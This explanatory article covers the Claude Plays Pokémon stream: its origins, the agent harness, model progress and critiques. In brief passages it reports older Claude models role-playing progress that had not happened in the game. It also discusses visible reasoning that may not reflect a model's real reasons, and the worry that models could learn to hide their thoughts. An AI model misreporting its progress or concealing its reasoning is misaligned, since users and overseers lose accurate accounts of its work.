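# David Hershey and the launch of Claude Plays Pokémon

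## How the side project began inside Anthropic

Claude Plays Pokémon is a public livestream on which Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, plays the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an engineer at the company, started it as a side project in June 2024. It went live on the streaming site Twitch in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first Claude model to finish the game was Opus 4.7, in May 2026.

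In early 2025, most people knew language models as chat boxes that answered questions. The stream let anyone watch one pursue a goal for days, with its reasoning shown beside the game. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview from the stream's first days, Hershey marvelled that 1,500 people were still watching after Claude had spent two days in one spot.

Hershey belongs to Anthropic's Applied AI team and works with customers who build agents. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by acting, seeing the result and acting again, without a person directing each step. A model on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness (or scaffolding), the software that gives the model tools, memory and information about its surroundings. To act, the model writes a request known as a tool call, such as "press A", and the harness presses the button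 in the game and sends back a picture of the result. One turn of this loop is called an action, or a "step" in some sources.

Memory is difficult to handle because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, its context window, and keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that the harness therefore has to resend the relevant past each turn. Three days into the stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions, with roughly one screenshot for each by Hershey's estimate. That is too much to fit in the context window, so the harness has to condense or discard most of it, and Hershey let Claude keep a file of its own notes to make up for the loss. Pokémon is a long-horizon task, one that takes hours or days and many steps that depend on each other, so a wrong note can make Claude repeat the same mistake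 days later.

### The game's milestones

In Pokémon Red, the player catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them in turn-based battles and uses them to beat eight Gym Leaders, each of whom gives a badge. The player starts upstairs in a house in Pallet Town and must first find the stairs, then the door. As the player leaves town, Professor Oak, who studies Pokémon, steps in and offers a choice of three as a first companion, or "starter". A short road leads north to Viridian City. After an errand for Oak, the player crosses Viridian Forest, a maze of trees, to reach Pewter City and face Brock, the first Gym Leader.

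Next comes Mt. Moon, a cave of several floors joined by ladders, then Misty's badge in Cerulean City and Lt. Surge's in Vermilion City. After that the order is less fixed. The player must win Erika's badge in Celadon City and four more, and get through a criminal gang's hideout, an office tower, a safari park with a limit on steps, and a ruined mansion. Eight badges open Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles. The player then has to beat the Elite Four, four strong trainers fought in a row, and finally the player's rival. Hershey did not see Claude reach Pewter City in 2024.

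### June 2024

Hershey has said he was mildly envious of some of Anthropic's more successful customers, who were building what he called "really cool agents", and wanted a playground where he could build some too. He thought he would go deeper if he enjoyed himself, so he looked for the "literal most fun" project. Someone else at Anthropic had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small first test. Hershey took up the idea and wrote a handful of agent frameworks to play the game.

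Hershey tried a few published agent designs before building his own, including Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft from the chip maker Nvidia. (Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*, another podcast interview with him, draws the same comparison, but adds that Voyager's progress owed more to its framework than to its model.) He thought he would learn most about Claude by writing the agent himself and then reading an enormous amount of the model's output. He had learned this way in graduate school, in a computer vision course taught by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. One assignment was to write gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn, from scratch, although ready-made software existed. Hershey credits that assignment with about 30% of his understanding of machine learning.

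The project also matched the advice he was giving at work. Part of his job was to help customers with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data. He told MLOps Community that he spent much of that time steering them away from it until they had got all they could out of the prompt. For Pokémon, he changed only the instructions and the software around Claude, and did not train the model on the game.

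Other accounts give different origins. Ben Sherry's article for the business magazine Inc., *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), traces the idea to a YouTube video about a program that had learned Pokémon by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for doing well. After seeing it, Anthropic staff built an environment in which Claude could try the game, and around June 2024 Hershey, a self-declared fan, made it his side project. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* instead names as the project's predecessor Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which about 1.16 million people typed button presses into a chat window and together finished Pokémon Red in just over two weeks. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of the Latent Space interview, mentions both Twitch Plays Pokémon and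 nostalgia for the game. In launch week, The Information reported that Hershey had gone looking, "on a bit of a whim", for a new way to track Claude's development that would show how the model coped with a long solo project.

These accounts mostly fit together, because where the idea came from is a separate question from why Hershey took it up. The video could explain how people at Anthropic first connected Claude to Pokémon, and the colleague's early test may well have contributed. Twitch Plays Pokémon supplied the name and an obvious precedent. Neither would have led Hershey to spend his spare time on the project if he hadn't wanted to build an agent of his own.

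The accounts agree less about measurement. The Information describes tracking Claude as the purpose from the start, while Hershey told MLOps Community that the game "became a measuring stick" along the way. He told Engadget something in between, that he had wanted a place to understand how Claude handles work over a very long period. The project seems more likely to have begun as a playground, because in June Hershey wrote several harnesses and kept changing them. Someone whose main aim was to compare models would have kept one harness unchanged. Still, all these accounts date from February to April 2025, after the hobby had become famous, and they rely heavily on Hershey's memory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from different people.

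Pokémon was a suitable choice partly because it doesn't penalize slow play. Nothing attacks while the character stands still, so a model can write a paragraph before every button press, a point that also appears in the Summify summary. The game is also open-ended. 3DTested reports that Hershey told the Wall Street Journal that Pokémon is "a lot less constrained than Pong" and other games that researchers had traditionally used.

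Extensive experiments could cost thousands of dollars in model usage, which partly explains why the side project developed inside Anthropic, the company that owned the model. Hershey said more than once that his wife thought he was spending too much time on it.

### What the early models managed

Hershey began retrying the game whenever Anthropic released a new model. The results below come from private runs, and published descriptions of them differ in some details.

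Claude 3.0 Sonnet, the oldest of the models, never got out of the house in Pallet Town, according to Anthropic's post *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which charts the Sonnet models' progress. The Information likewise reported that the model could not get the game going.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gave Hershey what he called "glimmers of hope". He told MLOps Community that it got out of the house and then "meandered around". In the early days, it was a big event when Claude left home and found Professor Oak, and Hershey told Engadget that he had tinkered for an "ungodly number of hours" to get it that far. In April 2025, he gave a talk at a hackathon for people building their own Pokémon agents. According to Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, he said there that the June model could barely get as far as choosing a starter. According to Sherry, it caught a Pokémon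 and left Pallet Town, while Futurism wrote that Claude 3.5 had stalled in Pallet Town.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. A player of Pokémon Red cannot catch a wild Pokémon before visiting Viridian City, so the "catch" in Sherry's version was quite possibly the starter that Oak gives the player. The accounts still differ on whether the model then found the road out of town.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, so many users called it Claude 3.6 Sonnet. (Sherry puts the release in September.) Hershey recalled in the podcast that it got "a little bit further" and had a starter Pokémon. According to the summary of his hackathon talk, it reached Viridian City, while Sherry writes that it got stuck one stage later, in Viridian Forest. In a 2026 guide, Anthropic compared how its models keep notes. A "Sonnet 3.5" was still in the second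 town after 14,000 steps and had filled 31 files, mostly with what other characters had told it, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. The second town is Viridian City, so this agrees with the talk summary, though the guide does not distinguish the June model from the October one.

The shared name probably explains some of the confusion, since a journalist who writes "Claude 3.5" may mean either model. Chance would explain more of it, because two attempts by the same model can end in different places. How far a run gets also depends on how long it is left running. Hershey's two accounts deserve the most weight because he watched the runs and his accounts are compatible. He said the June model struggled around Pallet Town and the October model reached Viridian City or a little past it. Nobody reports that either model earned a badge.

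Hershey was also rebuilding the harness between June and October, so the difference between those months can't all be attributed to the model. According to the hackathon summary, he had moved to a simpler loop of tool calls by October, and he told MLOps Community that he had stripped out a lot of complexity over time. Because the model and the harness changed at once, it is impossible to tell from these runs how much of the extra distance came from better software around Claude.

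How the models behaved when stuck may have been more telling than how far they got. Older versions of Claude would often declare that the game was "bugged" and request a reset, according to Summify. Sometimes a stuck model role-played its progress, describing advances that had not happened in the game. This is a serious fault in an agent, because a customer who delegates a day's work needs an accurate report of the result. A short question-and-answer test would probably not have exposed it.

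### The Slack channel

Hershey posted the results in a Slack channel that he named after the project. He shared clips and GIFs of the good moments, which excited his colleagues, and joked that he was Claude's social media manager. At first, most of the company was not paying attention, Engadget reported, and Anthropic had no plan to show the project to the public. Diane Penn, who leads product research at Anthropic, told Sherry that more people joined the channel every time Claude caught a Pokémon or won a battle, until the project had a cult following.

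With the October 2024 model, the channel was entertaining enough that Hershey considered a public release. He decided against it because Claude was, in his words, "pretty bad". It did not get very far, and he guessed that a stream would have amounted to a 12-hour experiment. The trouble with the October model was that too little happened between the failures. Failure alone was probably not the obstacle, since the stream he eventually launched had an audience even while Claude stood still for two days. Hershey later said the project was fun to watch because of the tension when Claude does something stupid for a long while, the viewer groans, and then Claude solves it. The October model rarely got as far as solving it.

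That changed with an early preview of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version in which Hershey felt that "you could squint and see signs of life". Anthropic said on social media, in a post reproduced by Futurism, that a researcher had tried the preview the week before and that Claude beat Brock within hours and Misty days later. The post did not mention the eight months of tinkering that came before. Claude then won its third badge, from Lt. Surge in Vermilion City. By then, Hershey told MLOps Community, people in the Slack channel were "freaking out" over each Gym Leader.

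Some of the channel's humour carried over to the public stream. Before the stream opened, staff held an internal poll to name the player's rival and chose Waclaud, after Wario and Waluigi, villains in the Super Mario games. Viewers loved the name and thought Claude had invented it, until Hershey admitted to Sherry that he had put it in the prompt.

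## The February 2025 launch and how the system worked

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. The same day, it published a research post about extended thinking, a new mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers or acts. A short part of the post presented the Pokémon results. On 25 February, Anthropic followed up with a thread on X and opened a Twitch channel, ClaudePlaysPokemon.

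Hershey already had an agent that could play, but he had no stream. Sherry reported in *Anthropic's Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* that Hershey and a small team hurried to build one after they learned that the Pokémon result would be in the announcement. The Information wrote that Anthropic wanted to share what had become a viral pastime among its staff with more people. According to Engadget, Hershey used Anthropic's own coding agent for much of the project's programming, including the overlay that helps Claude make sense of the game world.

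### What viewers saw

The channel described itself as "a passion project made by a person who loves Claude and loves Pokémon", according to Coombes in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. Viewers had to work out who that person was. In *Watching Claude play Pokemon*, McCollum guessed either a Claude super-fan or an Anthropic employee working in their own time, and the second guess was right.

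The channel's description said that Claude, unlike ordinary game bots that follow fixed rules, would play "entirely on its own". *Claude AI Now Plays Pokémon On Twitch* (Goodchild, 2025) quotes the description's warning that Claude would often misread Game Boy screens and "can be a little silly sometimes".

The stream showed the game on one side of the screen and Claude's written reasoning on the other. In one example from Engadget, Claude wrote that it had met a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, on the way to the point (24,24), and that it planned to flee and conserve resources. Claude then pressed one button. A timer on the stream later showed how long Claude had been in Mt. Moon.

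Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process visible in raw form, which suited a stream built around watching Claude think. In the research post, Anthropic's researchers said they did not know whether such text truly represents what goes on inside the model, and their results suggested that models very often act on factors they leave out of it. The text viewers could read before Claude pressed a button was therefore an imperfect guide to why Claude pressed it.

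The audience was modest and steady. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession*, published on 26 February, put it at almost 2,000 people. Dexerto's undated *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* gives 2,000, counted while a Jigglypuff kept putting Claude's Pokémon to sleep. Hershey gave a figure of 1,500 for about the third day. Twitch Plays Pokémon drew far more people, though its total covers the whole game, while the Claude figures count viewers at a single moment. Some viewers wrote in the chat that the stream had led them to subscribe to Claude Pro, at $18 a month.

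Claude played slowly and often made mistakes. Dexerto reported that it took about five hours to get through Viridian Forest. BGR reported that in the Pewter City gym, it mistook the man who gives tips to newcomers for Brock, the gym leader. It did better in battles, where viewers told each other they were surprised at how well it understood the effects of different attacks.

### One turn of the loop

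Hershey described the system to MLOps Community as "pretty simple". A technical blog post, *claude plays pokemon*, reconstructs it in more detail from the original livestream, and the two accounts match on the main parts.

At the start of each turn, the harness puts together a prompt containing tool definitions, standing instructions, Claude's own notes, a summary of earlier play and the most recent exchanges between Claude and the game. The standing instructions apparently never appeared on stream, but Anthropic described them as mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as telling Claude not to trust its own knowledge of Pokémon.

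Claude had read a good deal about the game in training and knew the Gym Leaders by name and in order. The instructions included the reminder about knowledge because this knowledge could also make Claude confidently wrong, and Hershey wasn't sure that it helped on balance, according to Summify. He also kept the instructions short because he found that new models played better without the warnings he had written against older models' mistakes. He called these warnings "band aids" and told MLOps Community that deleting them was his most common change with every new model.

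The harness gives Claude a screenshot, along with text containing facts read directly from the game's memory. Hershey called this readout "pretty minor", but the blog post's list makes it look more substantial: the character's exact location, money, badges and items, the health and moves of every Pokémon on the team, and which squares on the screen the character can walk on. If Claude misreads the screenshot, it can still learn from the text that it is one floor down in Mt. Moon, or that its Wartortle has 28 of 59 health points left. Engadget reported that Hershey added the readout for this reason.

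Claude writes out its reasoning, often in several paragraphs, and ends with a tool call. The harness carries out the call, takes a new screenshot, reads the memory again and returns both to Claude. Before the next turn starts, it also saves the state of the game and checks whether the record of recent play has grown too long.

Claude sees nothing between screenshots. If the character walks into a tree, Claude finds out only when the next screenshot shows him in the same place. A person playing would notice at once, without treating it as a separate problem to solve.

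The whole cycle took about 15 seconds on average, if Hershey's count of 16,884 actions covers three full days. In *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Hershey also published a minimal version of the code for other people to try. Its loop takes a screenshot, reads the game's memory, sends both to Claude, gets back an explanation and some commands, and carries out the commands.

### Buttons and Navigator

Claude had three tools. The most basic one let it press buttons. Claude listed the buttons it wanted, with pauses if necessary, and the harness pressed them in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy. One call could include several presses, such as up, up and right.

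Claude sometimes confused its own character with other people in the game, took text boxes for doors and tried to walk through walls. Hershey tried to explain ideas such as "the middle of the screen" in the prompt, but this did not fix the problem. He told MLOps Community that Claude had a poor grasp of the difference between where it was and where it wanted to go, but did a little better when it could just name the place.

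Navigator, the second tool, is built on that observation. Claude gives the coordinates of a point on the current screen. The tool works out which squares are open, finds the shortest path and presses the direction buttons. If there is no path, it returns an error message with the reason.

Navigator can take Claude around a corner, but only within the current screen. It can't plan a route through a cave with several floors, where the right ladder may be far off screen and the nearest one may lead to a dead end. Claude has to explore such a cave and remember what it found, which is why Mt. Moon remained so hard even with the tool.

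The readout from the game's memory spares Claude much of the work of interpreting the screen, so it seems to be a simplification too, although Hershey called Navigator the only real one he made for Claude. The original Game Boy had no colour, but McCollum noticed in the channel's "about" section that the stream used a fan-made full-colour patch of the game, which apparently helped Claude see the screen.

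Hershey gave Claude far less help than he could have. He told Engadget that he wanted to stay as close as he could to giving a model a game with no preparation or guidance. Programming a route through the game would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, and he already knew that it does.

### Memory across 560 summaries

The third tool lets Claude edit its knowledge base, the notes that stay in its prompt from one turn to the next. The harness regularly condenses everything else.

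Every 30 actions, the harness prompts Claude to summarize what it has just done, then clears the conversation and puts the summary at the start of a new one. Hershey compared this to an accordion, because the record repeatedly grows and is squeezed down again. By the time Hershey counted 16,884 actions, Claude had been through this roughly 560 times.

A fact stays in the summaries only if Claude copies it from each one into the next. If a fact had a 99% chance of being copied each time, its chance of surviving 560 summaries in a row would be about 0.4%. Claude could put everything into every summary, but Hershey said that the summaries then bloat. So he designed the knowledge base to hold whatever Claude would need much later, and clearing the conversation left it untouched.

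Claude can add, edit or delete sections of these notes. In the version that *claude plays pokemon* describes, the notes had sections for the current situation, progress in the game, current objectives and the items in the bag. After each summary, a second language model checked the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and gave Claude feedback. Viewers called this model the critic, or "Critique Claude".

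According to Summify's summary of Hershey's Latent Space interview, the knowledge base was limited to 8,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Everything Claude was to remember about the game had to fit in that space, which holds around 6,000 English words. The standing instructions took up about 1,000 tokens. Recent conversation and screenshots took up most of the rest of the prompt, which could reach about 100,000 tokens.

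The harness sends a prompt for every action, so if every prompt had been the maximum length, the first 16,884 actions would have involved about 1.7 billion tokens. The true figure must be lower, because the conversation starts short again after each summary, but the number of tokens helps explain why experiments were so expensive.

Claude's notes could be wrong. In one entry that the blog post reproduces, Claude wrote that it was standing in front of Cerulean City's Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and that three of its Pokémon were hurt. It was actually in front of an ordinary house. Claude caught this mistake easily because it tried to go in a few steps later and nothing happened.

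Even a correct note did not always change what Claude did. A viewer commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, saw Claude record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, then test the wall again whenever it came back. He also watched it reach a ladder that it rarely found, then turn back at once to check one that it had seen hundreds of times. He thought Claude was drawn to places that its notes mentioned often, which is the wrong instinct for exploring. He also suspected that its patience was a handicap, since a frustrated player would have tried something else.

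### The first three runs

Some viewers don't count the first run, which the LessWrong essay describes as basically a test run, so their numbering differs from the one used here.

Reporters probably watched the second run in launch week. Sherry found Claude in Mt. Moon on Thursday afternoon, 27 February, after more than 27 hours there, and Hershey said soon afterwards that it had spent two days in one spot. Both accounts would fit a single stay of 78 hours, the time Claude took to get out according to the essay. Claude walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and searched for exits along solid walls. It kept choosing the obvious route because it was closer, but that route was a trap.

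Claude did get through, and won its second badge from Misty in Cerulean City. But it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives north of the city, before a guard would clear the way south. It walked in circles, entered the same buildings again and complained that the game might be broken.

The essay also describes this run as reaching Vermilion City, which is probably a mistake, because Vermilion is south of Cerulean and a player who hasn't met Bill can't normally get there. The viewer who described the eastern wall remembered Claude endlessly searching Cerulean's southern edge, with a knowledge base made up almost entirely of false claims about its progress and how to advance. That memory fits the story about Bill much better.

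The person running the stream said "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. The run ended at 35,000 actions. The private run on Anthropic's chart had won a third badge in about the same number of actions, so a single missed conversation could greatly change how capable the same model looked.

For the third run, the team gave Claude a new memory system, with separate short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, store and archive. This meant Claude had more saved information to lose, but a regular viewer quoted in the essay thought the system improved its navigation.

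About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle. When a player's whole team faints, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center, which in this case was before the cave. Claude mistakenly concluded that it had already got through Mt. Moon and deleted all its notes on the route.

Accounts differ on why Claude then made all its Pokémon faint on purpose. Engadget describes this as one of Claude's more novel solutions, a way to escape from the cave. According to the viewer, Claude was right that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the route lies on both sides of Mt. Moon, and Claude wrongly decided that it could reach the city from the near side without going through the cave. The viewer says that whenever Claude wandered into the cave and made real progress toward the exit, it lost on purpose so that it could go back and look for this nonexistent road.

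The two descriptions are compatible. Losing on purpose is a quick way out of a cave, but it put Claude on the wrong side every time, so it was clever only if one ignores where Claude was trying to go. Another commenter, in a separate essay about this "blackout strategy", saw it as an ordinary search failure in which Claude settled on something that looked good locally and stopped looking for anything better.

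The first viewer put the chances of Claude questioning its mistake at "basically zero", but according to a later comment, the system's critic recognized that Claude was in a loop, and Claude then decided to go through Mt. Moon after all. It came out after about 68 hours, about ten hours sooner than in the second run.

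## Why Anthropic presented the game as evidence of progress

The research post on extended thinking presented the Pokémon results right after results on OSWorld, a test in which a model does tasks on a virtual computer by clicking and typing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet started at about the same level, but 3.7 did better as the number of steps grew. Anthropic called this "action scaling", the ability to keep acting and responding to what happens until an open-ended task is done. Pokémon tested the same ability over tens of thousands of steps, compared with the shorter computer tasks in OSWorld.

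The Pokémon chart plots the progress of successive Sonnet models. The horizontal axis shows the number of interactions with the game, and the vertical axis lists milestones such as collecting an item, reaching an area or beating a Gym Leader. When a model gets stuck, its line stays flat, however many more interactions it has. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the first house, the 3.5 models got stuck early, and 3.7 Sonnet won three badges.

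Anthropic wrote that 3.7 Sonnet was "super effective" at trying multiple strategies and questioning its assumptions, and that this let the model improve its own capabilities as it played. The model itself did not change during the game, so any improvement had to come through its notes and summaries.

In the post, Anthropic said it expected these capabilities to matter far beyond games, because a model that can stay focused on an open-ended goal would help developers build better agents. In *Anthropic's Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master*, Hershey said customers had often complained to him that older Claude models had trouble backing out of an assumption once it proved wrong. Claude had the same trouble in Pokémon, so if the new model recovered from its mistakes more often there, customers could hope for the same in their own work.

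### Why a game

Penn, the head of product research, gave two reasons for putting the game in the announcement. She told Sherry that Anthropic was slowly moving away from traditional benchmarks toward more "accessible" tests that more people could understand. She also thought that standard evaluations no longer captured how much more capable each new model was. She told The Information that they were like the SAT, the American college admissions exam, which she said doesn't measure how smart someone is. She added that multiple-choice questions can't show how well a model pursues a goal as an agent.

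Only the second reason makes the game evidence of progress, since a test can be easy to follow and still measure very little. But the research post contains an example of the problem Penn described. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic reported a score of 84.8% for 3.7 Sonnet, and 96.5% on the physics part. It got these scores by generating the equivalent of 256 answers to each question and using another model to choose among them. Few people outside the field could say what a few more points on such a test would mean, and the physics score had little room to rise.

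Hershey told MLOps Community that most tests of AI models, including GPQA and the general-knowledge exam MMLU, give the model one prompt and check whether its one response is right. Very few, he argued, test whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because ten hours of work is hard to grade. In Pokémon, beating a Gym Leader is "a thing that happens after 10 hours", and the game records the badge, so a badge became a rough sign that the model had stayed coherent over thousands of prompts.

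Researchers had used games this way for decades. Sherry mentions Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 and OpenAI's years of training models to play the online game Dota 2. Those systems were built to win their games, whereas Claude was a general-purpose model. Hershey was using the game to see how it handled a task it had not been trained to do.

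He also said that progress in video games is often "measurable and linear". Events in Pokémon Red do follow a linear order, at least early on, but the stages are very unequal. Claude got through Viridian Forest in hours and needed days for Mt. Moon. A model that earns three badges instead of two has made more progress in the game, but that doesn't show it is 50% more capable.

Anthropic's argument relies heavily on Claude not having been trained to play Pokémon, because otherwise winning three badges would have shown only that the training worked. Hershey told MLOps Community that part of the fun was watching Claude explore an environment it had never been trained for, and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also rejected a scripted route, because Claude would only have been following instructions.

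Still, Claude had read about Pokémon Red even though it was "not trained on the game," and a model can get further by remembering more of what it has read. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a much later model, Claude Fable 5, playing the remake FireRed after being told not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. The model nevertheless wrote down which starter its rival was about to choose, and planned the errand for Professor Oak 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel. Memory probably explains less of 3.7 Sonnet's progress, because most of its trouble was with finding its way around, and knowing the Gym Leaders' names doesn't help with that.

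### Hershey's smaller claim

Hershey often made more modest claims for the game than the company did. He told Engadget that he used Pokémon to get to know a new model and learn how it worked. He called the game a "goofy" way to show people that models could do more than chat. In launch week he told The Information that he suspected 3.7 Sonnet would not finish it. He expected the model to struggle in the Safari Zone, which limits the player's steps, because Mt. Moon had already shown that finding the best path was "not what we're good at yet".

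According to The Information, watching the games helped Hershey and other Anthropic researchers think more clearly about agents, and they hoped that unusual tasks would give them ideas that the standard tests had not. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether badges measure ability well. A model that spends two days in a cave earns no badges in that time, but someone who reads its output can find out what it misunderstood.

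The company's claim also depends on progress in the game going along with progress in other long tasks, and Hershey gave a reason to be careful about this. He told MLOps Community that a small problem often holds a model back. A model may be useless with spreadsheets because it keeps clicking on the wrong cell, and the whole task works once it clicks on the right one. He thought this had happened in Pokémon, where the old and new models had similar scores on some benchmarks but the difference in play was "night and day".

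This supports Penn's view that ordinary benchmarks miss important improvements, but it also means that a big jump on the Pokémon chart could come from a small change in the model, perhaps one that matters little outside the game. Hershey seems to have recognized this by April 2025, when he told Engadget that he didn't know how useful the game would be as an internal benchmark, because a "tiny set of skills" might be enough for Claude to beat it, and then it would no longer be very interesting.

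Hershey was also more restrained about what had improved. In the research post, Anthropic praised 3.7 Sonnet for questioning its assumptions, while Hershey told Engadget that it "spends less time stuck on assumptions". He said it would still act on a guess for hours, whereas earlier models would do so more or less forever. That is a real improvement, and his description fits the long stays in Mt. Moon much better than the post's wording does.

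### What caused the improvement

In its thread on X, Anthropic credited extended thinking for Claude's new Pokémon skills. According to Sherry, Hershey also said the skills were the direct result of extended thinking. In the research post, however, Anthropic credited both extended thinking and agent training, which presumably means training on tasks where the model uses tools over many steps.

The chart can't settle this because the older Sonnet models had no extended thinking and were also trained differently. The obvious test would be to have 3.7 Sonnet play with the same harness and instructions but with extended thinking switched off. Users could switch it off, so this was possible, but Anthropic's post contains no such result and Hershey didn't mention one in his launch-week interviews. The time required may be part of the reason. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates that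 the run to three badges took about 140 hours, and one run of each kind would not be enough because a single missed conversation can end a run.

It is also unclear how often 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking while it played. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, only Claude 4 models, the generation released in May 2025, can do extended thinking between tool calls. Earlier models would think once after receiving a message, then make their tool calls and react to the results without further extended thinking. In Pokémon, each new screenshot normally comes back as the result of a tool call. If Hershey's harness worked in the standard way, 3.7 Sonnet may have done extended thinking only when a new conversation began, or about once every 30 actions. The paragraphs it wrote before pressing a button would then have been ordinary text rather than extended thinking.

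A harness can get around this by sending every screenshot as a new message. It is unclear whether Hershey's did, but his later description suggests that the limit mattered. In a talk at an Anthropic developer event in May 2025, whose transcript is also titled *claude plays pokemon*, he explained what was new in Claude 4. He said that earlier models wrote their whole plan for the game in the first message, and that it was a terrible plan: enter a name, give the Pokémon nicknames and beat the game. On the screen for entering a name, if the cursor went off the left edge and reappeared on the right, they would decide that the game was bugged.

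Claude Opus 4 also found the cursor confusing. But it could think between tool calls, so it retraced the cursor's movements letter by letter, worked out that the cursor had wrapped around the screen, and carried on. This closely resembles the ability to question assumptions that Anthropic had praised in 3.7 Sonnet three months before. Both models may have had it to some degree. Even so, Hershey's talk makes it less likely that extended thinking alone explains what 3.7 Sonnet did, and makes agent training look more important.

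Anthropic did separate some of these factors on another task. In March 2025 it tested 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which a model handles requests from simulated customers. On the airline tasks, the model succeeded 37% of the time without special help. Extended thinking raised the rate somewhat, and a "think" tool, which let the model stop and reason after it had begun to act, raised it by about as much. The best result, 57%, came from combining the tool with instructions that gave examples of how to reason about a customer's request, and most of the gain came from adding the examples.

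Zork, a 1977 text adventure in which the player also has to explore and remember, may be a closer comparison to Pokémon than airline policies are. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found that turning on thinking made no difference to their scores. The models were newer than 3.7 Sonnet, and Zork has no pictures to misread, so we can't infer from the study what happened in Pokémon. But it does show that more thinking doesn't automatically make a model better at exploring.

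The τ-bench result also draws attention to Hershey's habit of deleting old warnings from the instructions. He told MLOps Community that play became "way better" after he did this. Part of the gain belongs to the model, since Hershey could remove the warnings because the new model no longer made the mistakes they were meant to prevent. But if the same model plays much better after an edit to its prompt, the prompt matters too, and Hershey gave no figure for how much.

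This affects how to read the chart, because Anthropic didn't specify in the post whether all the models had played with the same instructions. If each had a prompt suited to it, the comparison is fair in the sense that every model got the help it needed, but the chart measures Hershey's prompt writing along with the model. If they all had the newest and shortest prompt, the older models played without warnings written for them. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, Hershey would have had to swap the prompts between the old and new models.

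The improvement is still not in doubt. Luck or a few deleted sentences can't explain the gap between reaching Viridian City and winning a third badge, especially as Hershey had already spent months working with the 3.5 models. The best-supported explanation is the one in the research post, that extended thinking and agent training both helped, with an unknown contribution from the harness and the prompt. Hershey told Sherry that extended thinking was the direct cause, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

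### Reasoning that people could read

The same post gave three reasons for showing Claude's thinking. Users would find it easier to understand and check the model's answers. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals people intend, had already used contradictions between a model's private reasoning and its outward statements to look for deception. Many people also found it fascinating to watch Claude think, as the stream's audience did.

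But because the visible thought process may not reveal why a model acts as it does, Anthropic warned that monitoring it could not support strong arguments about the safety of current models. Anthropic also raised the more speculative worry that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they discovered during training that people would see them. For these reasons, it called the feature a "research preview" and left open whether future models would have it.

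The warning was about extended thinking, but there is no reason to trust the ordinary text on the stream more. This matters more for the claim that 3.7 Sonnet questioned its assumptions than for the badges, which the game records whatever Claude writes. A sentence such as "perhaps I was wrong about this wall" is weak evidence by itself, and a viewer would have to check whether Claude then stopped testing the wall. Hershey's remark about time spent stuck is stronger evidence because it describes something Claude did.

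Anthropic soon limited access to Claude's raw thinking. Developers using Claude 4 models normally receive a summary written by a different model, while 3.7 Sonnet continued to return the full text. Anthropic says in its documentation that it summarizes the thinking to prevent misuse. Anyone who built their own Pokémon agent with a Claude 4 model would therefore usually see only the summary.

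## What critics disputed and what later runs showed

### How well Claude played

Julian Bradshaw wrote *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* in March 2025, while the third run was stuck in Mt. Moon. He thought Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. He estimated 140 hours for three badges, based on the third run's pace of about 12,000 actions in 48 hours, and wrote that the average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

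Hershey's count from the first three days of the stream gives a similar figure, just under 150 hours. The comparison slightly favors Claude, because the 26 hours cover all eight badges and the Elite Four. If a person needs a third of that time for the first three badges, Claude was about 16 times slower. But some of the delay came from Claude writing several paragraphs before each action, so the delay depends on how fast the model produces text as well as how well it plays.

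The 26-hour figure is harder to defend. It comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report their own times. One commenter objected that only keen players who finish a game report a time there, and doubted that even half of those who have played a Pokémon game had finished it. Bradshaw replied that keen players were a reasonable comparison because Claude was also committed to finishing and had read a great deal about Pokémon, but the figure still leaves out everyone who tried hard and gave up.

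Another commenter remembered getting stuck in the first room at eight or nine, much as Claude 3.0 Sonnet did. The player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave, which isn't obvious, and the carpet sticks out a bit in the later remake, FireRed. Other players had mistaken the exit from Viridian Forest for a wall. The reporter who interviewed Hershey for The Information had got lost in Mt. Moon when he was eight. Bradshaw accepted that people get confused, but thought they were much better than Claude at getting unstuck, and that a six-year-old who kept at it as long as Claude would get much further. The commenter later conceded that there would have been little to complain about if Bradshaw had written "nine-year-old".

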